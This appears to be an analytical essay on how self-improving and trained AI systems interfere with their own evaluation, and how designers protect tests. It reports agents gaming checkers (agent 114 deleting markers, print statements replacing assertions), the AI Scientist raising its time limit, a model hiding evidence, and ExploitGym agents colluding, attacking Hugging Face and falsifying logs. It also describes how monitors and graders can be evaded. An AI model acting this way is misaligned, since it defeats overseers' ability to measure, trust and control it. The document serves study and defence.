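MONA's main drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that the evaluator can't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A MONA agent would be unlikely to find it. The agent can still surpass its teacher to some extent. If the approval equals the reward an expert would go on to earn after each action, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. In 2025, MONA's inventors thought that systems then probably didn't need it.

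### What an accept-or-undo test could borrow

The papers don't discuss accept-or-undo tests such as SSA, so we can only infer how far their designs would carry over. SSA cannot plan by the current reward function, because that requires a prediction of the future world and a reward function that can score it. SSA has only a clock and a total of the rewards already received.

SSA could, however, score past events with the old reward function. The system would save a copy of the reward function with each tag and keep a log of what happened in the world. Suppose a robot has delivered 0.2 parcels per step for 1,000 steps, earning 1 unit of reward per parcel. A change then leads it to rewrite its reward function so that every step gives a reward of 1, and it stops delivering. At time 1,100, SSA computes a reward rate of 1.0 since the change and 300/1,100 = 0.27 since birth, so it keeps the change.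 Under the old function, the rates would be 0 and 200/1,100 = 0.18, and SSA would undo the change.

The log and the saved function would have to be out of the learner's reach, and a designer who can manage that could usually have protected the reward function itself. The method would be useful mainly when people need to be able to update the function. If a person corrects it, the system can rescore the whole log with the corrected version, and the learner can't resist because it has no foresight. Rescoring doesn't help if the robot falsifies the parcel counter, because the log will then contain the false numbers.

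MONA conflicts with the purpose of SSA, which is to keep changes whose benefits come late. Replacing reward with approval would not by itself remove the incentive to interfere. Suppose honest work gets an approval of 0.3 per step, and a change makes the learner cover the camera. That step gets 0, but the evaluator then sees a clear floor and gives 1 for each of the next 99 steps. The average since the change is 0.99, so SSA keeps the change. An evaluator could instead approve every self-modification in advance, but the 1995 learner made far too many for a person to review, and hardly anyone could tell whether a higher probability for Mov in one program cell was part of a good plan.

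Decoupled approval fails for a less obvious reason. It protects comparisons between two actions at the same time, but SSA compares two periods. In the example with work and tampering, a learner that tampers 10 percent of the time gets an average rating of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.586 over all its questions. A learner that tampers half the time gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.65. SSA would therefore keep a change that raised tampering from 10 to 50 percent, even though work gets better ratings than tampering in both periods.

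Uninfluenceable learning carries over most easily, in a very simple form. The designer can train a reward function on human judgements and freeze it before the learner starts, so the learner can't influence the training. But the designer loses the chance to learn from people during the run, and the learner can still corrupt the frozen function's inputs.

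## Protecting the tests of agents that rewrite their own code

The 1995 learner changed itself by raising and lowering probabilities more or less at random, whereas some of today's agents rewrite their own source code. Such an agent is a large language model, which produces text, and a program around it that gives the model instructions, runs the commands it writes and shows it the results. A model that can write code can also rewrite that program, so the designer again has to decide which rewrites to keep and how to protect the test used to judge them.

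### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues use a measured score instead of the proof that a change would help, which Schmidhuber required in 2003. They consider such a proof impossible in practice, because a new tool may help an agent in one setup and confuse it in another.

Their system starts with a single coding agent, a small Python program with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. Each round then goes as follows:

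1. An outer program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement, written like a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent carries out the proposal in its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The outer program runs the new agent on a benchmark, a fixed collection of programming tasks. If the agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score.

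The agent may rewrite its tools, its prompts and the order in which it works, but not the language model inside it, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues kept the archive and the rule fixed to save computation, and they suggest letting a later version edit both. Their ethics statement lists "evaluation harnesses", the scripts that run the tests, as within the scope of self-improvement, although they describe edits only to the agent's own code.

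A new agent doesn't need a good score to survive. The score only affects how often the outer program picks the agent as a parent. The chance is proportional to

1/(1 + e<sup>−10(α − 0.5)</sup>) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves 50 percent of tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.1. One that solves 20 percent and has no children gets 0.047, so the outer program picks it about half as often. Once the better agent has ten working children, its weight is 0.045 and the neglected agent is slightly more likely to be next.

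SSA undoes a change if reward comes more slowly afterwards, whereas this system keeps such a change in the archive and may build on it later. The score fell twice along the best agent's line of ancestors. With the archive, the final score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from Python projects, was 50.0 percent. It was 23.0 percent when Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always built on the latest working agent.

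The original agent had solved 20.0 percent of the SWE-bench tasks. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. In a control run where the original agent made all the modifications, the SWE-bench score reached only 39.0 percent. This suggests that the agents became better at modifying agents, but a run on SWE-bench took two weeks and cost about $22,000, and the three repeat runs that Zhang and colleagues describe used the cheaper Polyglot.

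The Polyglot results also show that the score used to select an agent can overstate its performance. The best agent scored 38.0 percent on the 50 tasks used during the search, but 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. The original agent scored about 14 percent on both, so the 50 tasks were not simply easier. Picking the highest of many noisy scores favours agents that scored well by chance, and the proposed improvements came from logs of those same tasks.

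On SWE-bench, the model that proposes improvements is also given the official tests for the failed task, which the agent does not get, so its proposals could contain hints about them. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and code changes and found no sign of memorised answers. They also tested the best SWE-bench agent on Polyglot, which the search had not used, and it scored 28.9 percent, double the original agent's score. Answers memorised from SWE-bench could hardly have produced this gain. Other transfer results are less impressive. The best Polyglot agent improved the SWE-bench score only from 20.0 to 24.5 percent. With two other language models, it beat the original agent on Polyglot by little more than one percentage point, which could easily be noise.

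### A perfect score without the improvement

When its input becomes very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model used in the SWE-bench agents, sometimes writes out a command and its result as plain text without running the command. In one example from a further experiment, it reported that six database tests had passed, although it had not run them. Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, adds in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the agent later took the invented log as evidence that its code worked.

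Zhang and colleagues set up a new run with a different score to fix this. Whenever the agent's program ran a tool, it wrote special markers into the log. A checker then searched the model's own text for these markers. If they appeared there, the model had imitated a tool call without making one.

Each agent worked on three SWE-bench tasks and could earn up to 2 points on each: up to 1 for inventing no tool calls and, if it invented none, up to 1 more for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks. The agents could not see the checker while modifying themselves, and they were instructed not to change the markers.

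Over 150 rounds, two agents stood out. Agent 96 scored 1.67 without gaming the check. Its ancestors had improved the logging and tried several remedies, such as deleting a claimed tool call from the text when no tool had run. Agent 114 reached a perfect 2.0 after two modifications, the second of which removed the markers and recorded each tool's name, input and result in a different format. This didn't stop the model from inventing tool calls, but it presumably had no markers left to copy, so the checker found no invented calls.

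The agent never touched the hidden checker, but it could rewrite the code that produced the markers the checker relied on, and only an instruction protected those markers. A checker that takes x, y and z from the learner's own work cells has the same flaw.

The change doesn't prove that the agent intended to cheat. Its new code contains the comment "Use structured format instead of text markers", which a programmer might write during an ordinary clean-up. The change would have raised the score whatever the reason for it. But Zhang and colleagues saw this kind of hacking more often when the agents could see the checking functions, so some of the changes were probably responses to how the score worked.

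Sakana AI says it caught the problem because the system records every change and the agent it came from. Anyone who read the last modification could see that it removed the markers. One future safeguard that Zhang and colleagues mention, and that Schmidhuber's learner already mostly had in 1995, is an unmodifiable part of the system that evaluates the rest and can halt it.

### Earlier systems and their faults

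*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) had already tried self-improvement on a smaller scale. An *improver* is a program that takes some code and a utility function, which scores code, and uses a language model to look for a better version. Because the improver is also code, it can work on itself:

I<sub>t</sub> = I<sub>t−1</sub>(û, I<sub>t−1</sub>, L)

Here I<sub>t</sub> is the improver after t rounds, L is the language model, and û is a score for improvers based on how much they improve solutions to other tasks. Only the improver changes from round to round.

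The STOP experiments also suggest that hiding the criterion can hinder improvement. The system made substantial improvements less often when it was given an English description of the utility function instead of its source code. A designer therefore has to weigh this loss against the extra hacking that Zhang and colleagues saw when agents could read the checker. One compromise is to explain the scoring rules but withhold the test examples.

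The AI Scientist, developed by Sakana AI and two universities, automates machine learning research by proposing ideas, writing and running experiments, and producing a paper. It edits the code of its experiments, and *The AI Scientist* (2024) mentions research on the system's own code only as a possible next step. Its designers gave each run a time limit. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that when some experiments took too long, the system changed the limit in its execution script from two hours to four instead of making the experiments faster.

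The time limit was part of the code that the agent was supposed to edit, so the designer lost control of the computing time. The results of a four-hour experiment may be correct, but a method that ran for four hours may beat one that ran for two only because it had more time. By contrast, the 1995 learner had no instruction that could write to its clock.

In February 2025, Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which combines a language model with evolutionary search to write *kernels*, small programs that run on graphics processors. The company claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. Outsiders could not confirm this. *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*, a news story reposted under the name Kowatek, mentions one user who measured a threefold slowdown.

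*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that Sakana AI then admitted the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code. In a number of cases, the exploit let the system avoid the correctness check. The newsletter Import AI (2025) compares this to marking one's own homework.

Such a fault could arise if an evaluator computed the correct answer, released the memory that held it, and then gave the same memory to the kernel for its output. A kernel that did nothing would then appear to return the correct answer in almost no time. A search for speed would strongly favour this kernel, because no program that computed the answer could be faster.

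### Wider write access in newer agents

Several newer systems let agents change more of themselves, or change themselves while running. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Gödel Agent, which replaces parts of its own program as it runs, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools while it works on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and a system called Hyperagents also let the agent edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. The benchmark can still be out of the agent's reach in such systems, but the fewer parts remain in the outer program, the more carefully the designer has to check that the evaluation is one of them.

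The Huxley-Gödel Machine, also included in the survey, rates an agent using its *clade* (the agent and its descendants). Like SSA, it therefore credits an early change for later successes, whether or not the change contributed to them.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* treats the gaming of tests as a central failure of systems that repeatedly improve code. The study covers thousands of runs with three leading models, on graphics kernels and algorithms. The agents improve their code against an easily computed proxy, while the researchers hold back a set of real tasks for a more realistic evaluation. The study defines reward hacking as improving the proxy score while performance on the more realistic evaluation stays the same or falls.

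### Automated researchers with a separate evaluator

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, describe the most thorough separation of agents from their tests among these systems. Their agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, look for ways to train faults such as deception out of small language models. The agents write programs that train these models, rather than rewriting their own program. They keep notes on what worked and build on the best methods. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 did the same for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than itself.

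An earlier study of such agents, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), gave reason to expect cheating. According to a second-hand summary, CCM Design Engineer's *Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production*, one agent guessed the most common answers to mathematics problems, and another probed the evaluation server for the correct labels.

In the August study, each fault has three to five benchmarks that the agents try to improve. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculates how much of the possible improvement the method achieved:

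(score − baseline)/(1 − baseline)

If the untrained model scores 0.5 and the trained one 0.75, the method has closed half the gap to 1. The evaluator combines the results from different benchmarks with a geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n values. A method that closes 90 percent of the gap on one benchmark and nothing on another gets 0, whereas an ordinary average would give 45 percent. An agent therefore can't win by exploiting a weakness in a single benchmark.

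Chen and colleagues protect the scoring in several ways:

- The agent submits a trained model to a separate evaluator, which returns only totals. The agents know which benchmarks they are working on but never see the test examples.
- One further benchmark per fault is held out. Its data belong to a separate user account on the computer, and the operating system prevents the agents' account from reading them.
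- Before training, a monitor, also based on Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code and rejects any use of benchmark data. Its approval covers only that exact version of the code, and the evaluator refuses to score anything else.
- The agent has to describe its method in a short paper before seeing any results. The system then freezes the paper, so the agent can't invent a new rationale afterwards.

For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. Chen and colleagues then had language models check the record of every attempt, including the agents' reasoning, for cheating. They confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4 percent), some of which cheated in more than one way. Ten used training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight tried to mislead the monitor about a forbidden plan. None of these reached the top three.

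The most common form, with 26 cases, was resubmitting the same model in the hope of a better score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". If the random error in a score has a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten submissions will score about 3 points too high on average. One such resubmission, of a method that was already effective, reached the top three. The agents couldn't alter the evaluator, but they could choose when and how often it tested them.

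The 2.4 percent figure includes only cheating that the monitors detected. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on reward might tamper with the scoring. The check for damage to a model's other abilities is also fairly weak. It lets through most drops of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points, and the reported methods scored lower on a test of following instructions for all ten faults.

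### Who can write each part

In the table, "not involved" means the part played no role in the reported failure. The AI Scientist's time limit counts as part of the record of reward and time.

| Part of the criterion | Darwin Gödel Machine (tool-use run) | AI Scientist | AI CUDA Engineer | Automated researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of reward | Hidden checker, but the agent's code writes the markers | Not involved | Evaluation code that the system could exploit through memory | Separate evaluator with data the agents cannot read |
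| Record of reward and time | Outer program | The agent can edit the time limit | Not involved | Evaluator computes the scores |
| Acceptance test | Outer program | Not involved | Not involved | Monitor and evaluator, though agents can try to mislead the monitor |
| Saved earlier versions | Archive kept by the outer program | Not involved | Not involved | A copy of the code posted with each result |
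| Moment of testing | Outer program, after each modification | Not involved | Not involved | The agent, by submitting a model |
| Part that failed | Source of reward | Time limit | Source of reward | Moment of testing, in a few cases |

None of these agents needed to rewrite the rule for accepting changes. In the Darwin Gödel Machine and the AI CUDA Engineer, the result was already false when the rule was applied to it.

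### What each protection catches and misses

A held-out test detects gains that depend on the tasks used for selection. For example, the best agent's score fell on the full Polyglot benchmark. A lucky resubmission will also usually lose its advantage on new tasks. Even an existing second benchmark can reveal a problem. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a model in training that improved by 20 percent on one benchmark over a weekend but not on others, which led the company's researchers to discover a reward hack.

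But a held-out test with the same flaw as the original will miss the hack. If Zhang and colleagues had given agent 114 three new tasks and scored them with the same marker check, the agent would probably have earned another perfect score. A held-out test also becomes less reliable each time someone uses it to choose between candidates. Chen and colleagues use theirs to decide which method to examine further, so they treat it as part of the selection. Their final test is a set of conversations in which another model generates new situations to provoke the fault.

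Running the evaluator as a separate process, with its own clock and copies of the answers, protects against the failures of the AI Scientist and the AI CUDA Engineer. The process that starts an experiment can stop it after two hours, whatever limit the script contains. It can also keep the correct answer in memory that the kernel can't reach, and fill the output area with meaningless values before each run so a kernel that does nothing fails the test.

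Even when the evaluator is separate, the agent may tailor what it submits to the test. A model trained on data that imitate a benchmark looks like any other submission. The designer also has to control what information the evaluator returns. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model that proposed improvements received the hidden SWE-bench tests, while Chen and colleagues return only totals.

Logs that the agent can't edit would have prevented agent 114's perfect score. The agent's program wrote the markers itself, but a separate service could run the tools and keep its own list of calls. The evaluator would then compare each tool call reported in the model's output with this list, and any report without a matching entry would be false. Changing the markers or the format of the agent's own log would not affect this check. However, the list shows only that a call took place, so an agent could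 still satisfy the check by running a test that always passes, or earn the second point on each task with pointless commands.

Human reviewers can notice faults that no automatic check was designed to find, as they did with agent 114 and the AI CUDA Engineer's kernels. But they need to know what to look for. To someone unfamiliar with the markers, the change behind agent 114 would look like a harmless improvement to the log. Reviewers also have limited time. A person could read all 150 modifications in that run, but for 1,601 methods Chen and colleagues relied on short papers and automated monitors. A monitor built on the same model as the agents may miss the same faults they do.

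Reviewers can start with the most sudden jumps in score, such as a perfect result after two modifications. They should finish checking an accepted change before the system builds on it. Otherwise the modified agent's descendants may inherit any fault, and removing that one agent from the archive won't be enough.

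## Checking whether a trained model interferes with its own grading

When an agent rewrites its own code, a reviewer can read the changes. Training a language model instead adjusts billions of numerical weights, and nobody can yet tell from the weights alone whether a model has become more likely to interfere with its grading. Researchers therefore have to watch how the model behaves, either in real use or in experiments that give it a chance to interfere.

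### A model that sets its own reward

Africa and Ting tested their lemma by training two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. There were three conditions:

- Control: the model answers, and an external score for the answer is its reward.
- Honest: the model also grades its own answer from 0 to 1, but the external score is still the reward.
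- Selfgrade: the model grades its own answer, and that grade is the reward.

The Honest and Selfgrade models received the same instructions, so they differed only in whether the grade set the reward. The training method makes behaviour more likely when its reward is above a running average. Each run lasted 500 rounds and used 100 examples, so each example appeared five times.

On summarisation, Llama's reward under Selfgrade rose to about 0.95, but the external score of its summaries was only about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under Control. Africa and Ting also report grade inflation, the average grade minus the average external score. For summaries, it was 0.92 under Selfgrade and 0.55 under Honest. For film reviews, it was about 0.20 under Selfgrade. Under Honest, it was close to zero or negative for both film reviews and arithmetic.

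Training probably did not cause the 0.55. Under Honest, the model gives its grade after the answer, and the grade doesn't affect the reward. The updates to its grading therefore cancel out on average, and the model grades roughly as it did before training. Africa and Ting call this baseline overconfidence, but some of it may come from the external score. That score, ROUGE, measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words scores low. A model that gives such a summary 0.75 isn't necessarily overrating it.

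Under Selfgrade, the model is also unlikely to recover. Once nearly all its grades are close to 1, the running average is too, so no answer scores much above or below it. Training then has almost no effect, however bad the summaries are.

Mistral still got 75 percent of the arithmetic right under Selfgrade while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the inflation as two sources of reward that add up. But a correct answer earns nothing by itself under Selfgrade, so a simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do the arithmetic and training did little to discourage it.

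The experiment confirms that a model can learn through training to inflate its reward when the designer gives it a direct way to do so. The setup resembles the earlier one in which the learner's reward total was in work cell 5, and it doesn't test whether a model would look for a grade that someone had tried to protect. Africa and Ting acknowledge that both models are small and the manipulation is simple. They also warn that ignoring the self-grade may not be enough for a more capable model, which might inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it.

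### Experiments that leave the test within reach

In 2024, Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function in a new task without having been trained to. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such studies, notes that this happened in less than 1 percent of attempts and that the training sequence was artificial. Neither retraining the models not to game the earlier tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour. The review also criticises the prompts in a 2025 study by Bondarenko and colleagues of reasoning models that game their tasks. It rates the evidence from the two studies together as a consistent but weak positive signal.

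A tampering rate below 1 percent would not protect a developer who kept training the model on the task where tampering earns reward. Suppose a model tampers once in 1,000 attempts, and each round of training raises the odds of tampering by 10 percent. After about 73 rounds, it would tamper in half its attempts. If it started at one in 100,000, this would take about 121 rounds. A starting rate 100 times lower therefore delays this by only 48 rounds, unless the behaviour is so rare that it never comes up in training.

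Tampering is easier to recognise in later experiments. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a model that writes code and can also modify the environment that tests the code. The original test function contains assertions, lines that stop the program with an error if a result is wrong. The model learns to replace them with print statements, which only display text, so the test passes whatever the code does. A researcher can detect this by comparing the test function with the original. The designers gave the model write access deliberately, to study a reproducible case of tampering, so the experiment does not show how often models get such access elsewhere.

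ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, does not require special write access. It gives coding agents tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions. An agent that follows the instructions must fail some tests, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating, and nobody has to judge the agent's intentions. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes this and several other controlled experiments, and argues that the field still lacks a theory of when and why models cheat. It borrows hypotheses from criminology without claiming that the machines are offenders.

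One possible explanation is that capable models settle too early on whatever scores well. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits the AI safety gridworlds, a set of small puzzles in which the agent's reward can differ from what the designer wants. A language model is competent enough from the start to find a rewarding strategy quickly, and it settles on that strategy before discovering the safe one. According to the study, standard ways of improving exploration and credit assignment may not solve this. The results concern rewards that are poor proxies for the real goal, which is a broader problem than tampering, but a model could settle on an easy way of tampering for the same reason.

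Learning to cheat can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic researchers studied this in November 2025 with programming tasks from the company's production training. They gave a model information about possible reward hacks, then trained it on tasks where those hacks worked. The model learned to cheat and also behaved worse in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging research code. The tasks were more realistic than those of 2024. But the researchers had supplied the information and chosen vulnerable tasks, so we can't infer from the result how likely ordinary training is to have the same effect.

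### One model with three time horizons

Outside experiments designed to provoke cheating, evaluators first encounter it as a measurement problem. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent set-up. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task forbids. Sol sometimes obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers.

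METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

For example, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solving three honestly, cheating on five and failing two. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 80 percent if it counts as success, and 60 percent if the evaluator excludes the five attempts that involved cheating. The tasks are beyond the model's time horizon under the first scoring rule and within it under the other two.

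None of the three methods measures how well the model would have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success measures the model's ability to pass the test by any means. Leaving the attempts out removes data selectively, from the tasks on which the model cheated. For Sol, this left METR with no data for several of the informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

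Even the 11.3-hour estimate could be too high, because any cheating that METR missed counts as honest success. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks, but based this on the general trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's bad behaviour was so easy to see, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It would worry more if a later model showed much less of this behaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI reported incidents to METR, including some in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication and had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information, though METR says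 the review changed none of its conclusions.

### Agents that went looking for the scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to test whether agents could exploit security flaws in software. It started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, and some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

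Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that, within hours, the agents could produce the answers ExploitGym required without solving the tasks. However, the agents believed that the scorer would also check the record of their actions and reject any answer they had obtained in the wrong way. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not implemented this check, so the answers would have passed.

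The agents then spent days trying to get around a check that didn't exist. They tried to alter the software they were supposed to attack, the records of their own actions, and the grading itself. Some risked or gave up their own tasks to collect information about the scorer for the others. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these efforts. Wijk and colleagues judge that its main purpose was to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

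This differs from earlier accounts of the incident, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, which says the agents broke in to steal solutions for the benchmark. The difference matters to a designer because better protection for the answers would not have removed the agents' main reason for breaking in. Keeping the scorer secret did not remove that reason either. Zhang and colleagues saw more hacking when their agents could read the checking code, but the agents in this incident couldn't read it and went looking for it.

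The agents had limited success in falsifying their records. In about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined, an agent had made the record show a false result for one of its commands, but all the cases they saw were small tests. They saw no agent successfully edit the original transcripts afterwards. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. Most of the deception was aimed at an automated scorer.

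Much of this work brought the individual agents no reward, so it looks like planning rather than an accident. But Greenblatt reports, citing OpenAI, that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. Training may therefore have strengthened some of these behaviours before the evaluation began, and the investigation did not cover that period.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts, each extremely long. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they describe those readers as often unreliable. Their claims about motives rest largely on the written reasoning of the agents in the transcripts, so they also depend on whether that reasoning accurately reflects what the agents were doing.

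OpenAI has since changed how it contains its models. It writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) that the incident showed why it should not rely on isolation alone. It now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to escape to find weaknesses. It also requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and has held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards.

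### Why there is still no rate

The experiments show that a model can learn to interfere with its grading under particular conditions, and the July incident shows that agents have tried it in a real evaluation. Neither shows how often trained models do this. Experimenters choose how tempting and easy the interference is, so the rate they measure depends on those choices. METR believes even the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

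Seven hundred agents took part in the July incident, but they were exchanging ideas and assignments, so their decisions were not independent. If the first few had failed to contact one another, perhaps none of the others would have joined. For estimating a rate, the incident is closer to one observation than to 700. People also hear about incidents because something went wrong, and seldom learn how many similar runs went well.

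According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, preferably with independent researchers. A complete log would show how many cases there were, but calculating a rate would also require the companies to publish how many runs gave a model the opportunity to interfere.

Anthropic has published figures closer to a rate, but they cover harmful or forbidden actions in general. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automated monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A second system reviewed their activity afterwards and passed about 50 high-priority cases a week to people.

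The rate of one in 47,000 is for blocked decisions, so it includes false alarms and omits violations the monitor missed. A company could correct for both. Suppose reviewers found that half of the blocked actions were real violations, and the monitor caught 80 of 100 violations planted by testers. The 21,000 blocked actions would then imply about 13,000 real violations (21,000 × 0.5/0.8). This estimate would still be too low if real violations were harder to recognise than planted ones, which is likely if an agent is trying to hide them.

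### Models that rate their own contribution

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" means the model can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. This is the second-highest level on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale comes from the research group Epoch AI and that Anthropic applied it by examining internal work records, including Slack messages. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

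This arrangement separates the rating from the work. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Claude is rewarded for a high rating, so the arrangement is closer to Africa and Ting's Honest condition than to Selfgrade. But under Honest, their models also overrated themselves most when the task was ambiguous, and deciding who led a piece of research is fairly ambiguous. The rater and the worker also come from the same company and probably share many habits of judgement. Claude may have written some of the records itself, since AI takes part in most of the work they describe. If its notes exaggerate its role, they would mislead even an unbiased rater.

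Even a modest rating error could inflate the reported share of work at AL4. At the next level down, AL3, the model does large parts of a task under close human direction. Anthropic puts more than 90 percent of its research and development at AL3 or above. If the true figures were 19 percent at AL4 and 71 percent at AL3, and the rater mistook one in ten AL3 tasks for AL4, the reported share at AL4 would be 19 + 7.1, or about 26 percent.

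In February, less than 1 percent of all work received the "leads" rating, so the rater can't have been giving it to much work that didn't deserve it. The rise to 26 percent is therefore hard to explain by a constant bias alone. It could still partly reflect a growing number of borderline tasks, or a change in the rater or the records. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Human experts could check the model's ratings by rating a random sample without seeing them, preferably using what happened on the project as well as the written records.

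### Graders that do not see the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes how an automated monitor can read this text and flag signs of harmful behaviour, such as a plan to cheat. OpenAI tries to keep this reasoning from affecting the reward. Under its September 2026 guidelines, summarised in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, automated graders should not see a model's reasoning during reinforcement learning.

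Suppose honest work scores 0.6, and successful cheating scores 1 unless the grader detects it. A grader with access to the model's reasoning gives 0 when that reasoning includes a plan to cheat.

| What the model does | Reward if the grader sees the reasoning | Reward if it sees only the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cheats and writes down the plan | 0 | 1 |
| Cheats without mentioning the plan | 1 | 1 |

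If the grader has access to the model's reasoning, training favours cheating without revealing the plan there. Withholding the reasoning from the grader removes the incentive to hide the plan, so a separate monitor can find it. Training still favours cheating, though, because the reward is no harder to cheat. To address this, OpenAI's guidelines separately recommend that developers clean up the training tasks and penalise attempts to exploit them.

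The reward still affects the reasoning indirectly. In the Honest condition of Africa and Ting, the self-grade came after the answer and could not influence the reward. A chain of thought comes before the answer and helps determine it, so training strengthens whatever reasoning leads to well-rewarded answers. The same weights also produce both the reasoning and the answer, so a model trained not to reveal something in its answers may also learn to leave it out of its reasoning. Earlier tests suggested that these effects were small. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning, at the scale then usual for leading models, didn't appear to make the reasoning much less useful to a monitor.

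Developers can also expose a model's chain of thought to its graders by accident. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that this happened during part of the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, despite the company's policy. OpenAI discovered it with a new automated detection system. The company found no clear loss in how well monitors could use the reasoning, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

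Redwood Research, an outside safety organisation, mostly agrees with OpenAI in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The grader that was accidentally shown the model's reasoning scored 1.5 percent of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The review also mentions a similar mistake at Anthropic, which exposed the reasoning in 8 percent of the training episodes for three models. OpenAI's tests make a large effect on GPT-5.4 Thinking unlikely, but Redwood Research says they could have missed a small one that mattered.

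For example, the model might have mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1 percent of the affected attempts and received a lower reward each time. Since 1.5 percent of all attempts were affected, that would be about one attempt in 67,000. (The review gives a rate ten times as high, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) In a run of 100 million attempts, the model would still have received the lower reward 1,500 times. It might have learned to stop mentioning the goal while its reasoning stayed just as informative about everything else, so OpenAI's general measure would have shown no change. The review puts the chance that the training suppressed such mentions at perhaps 3 percent.

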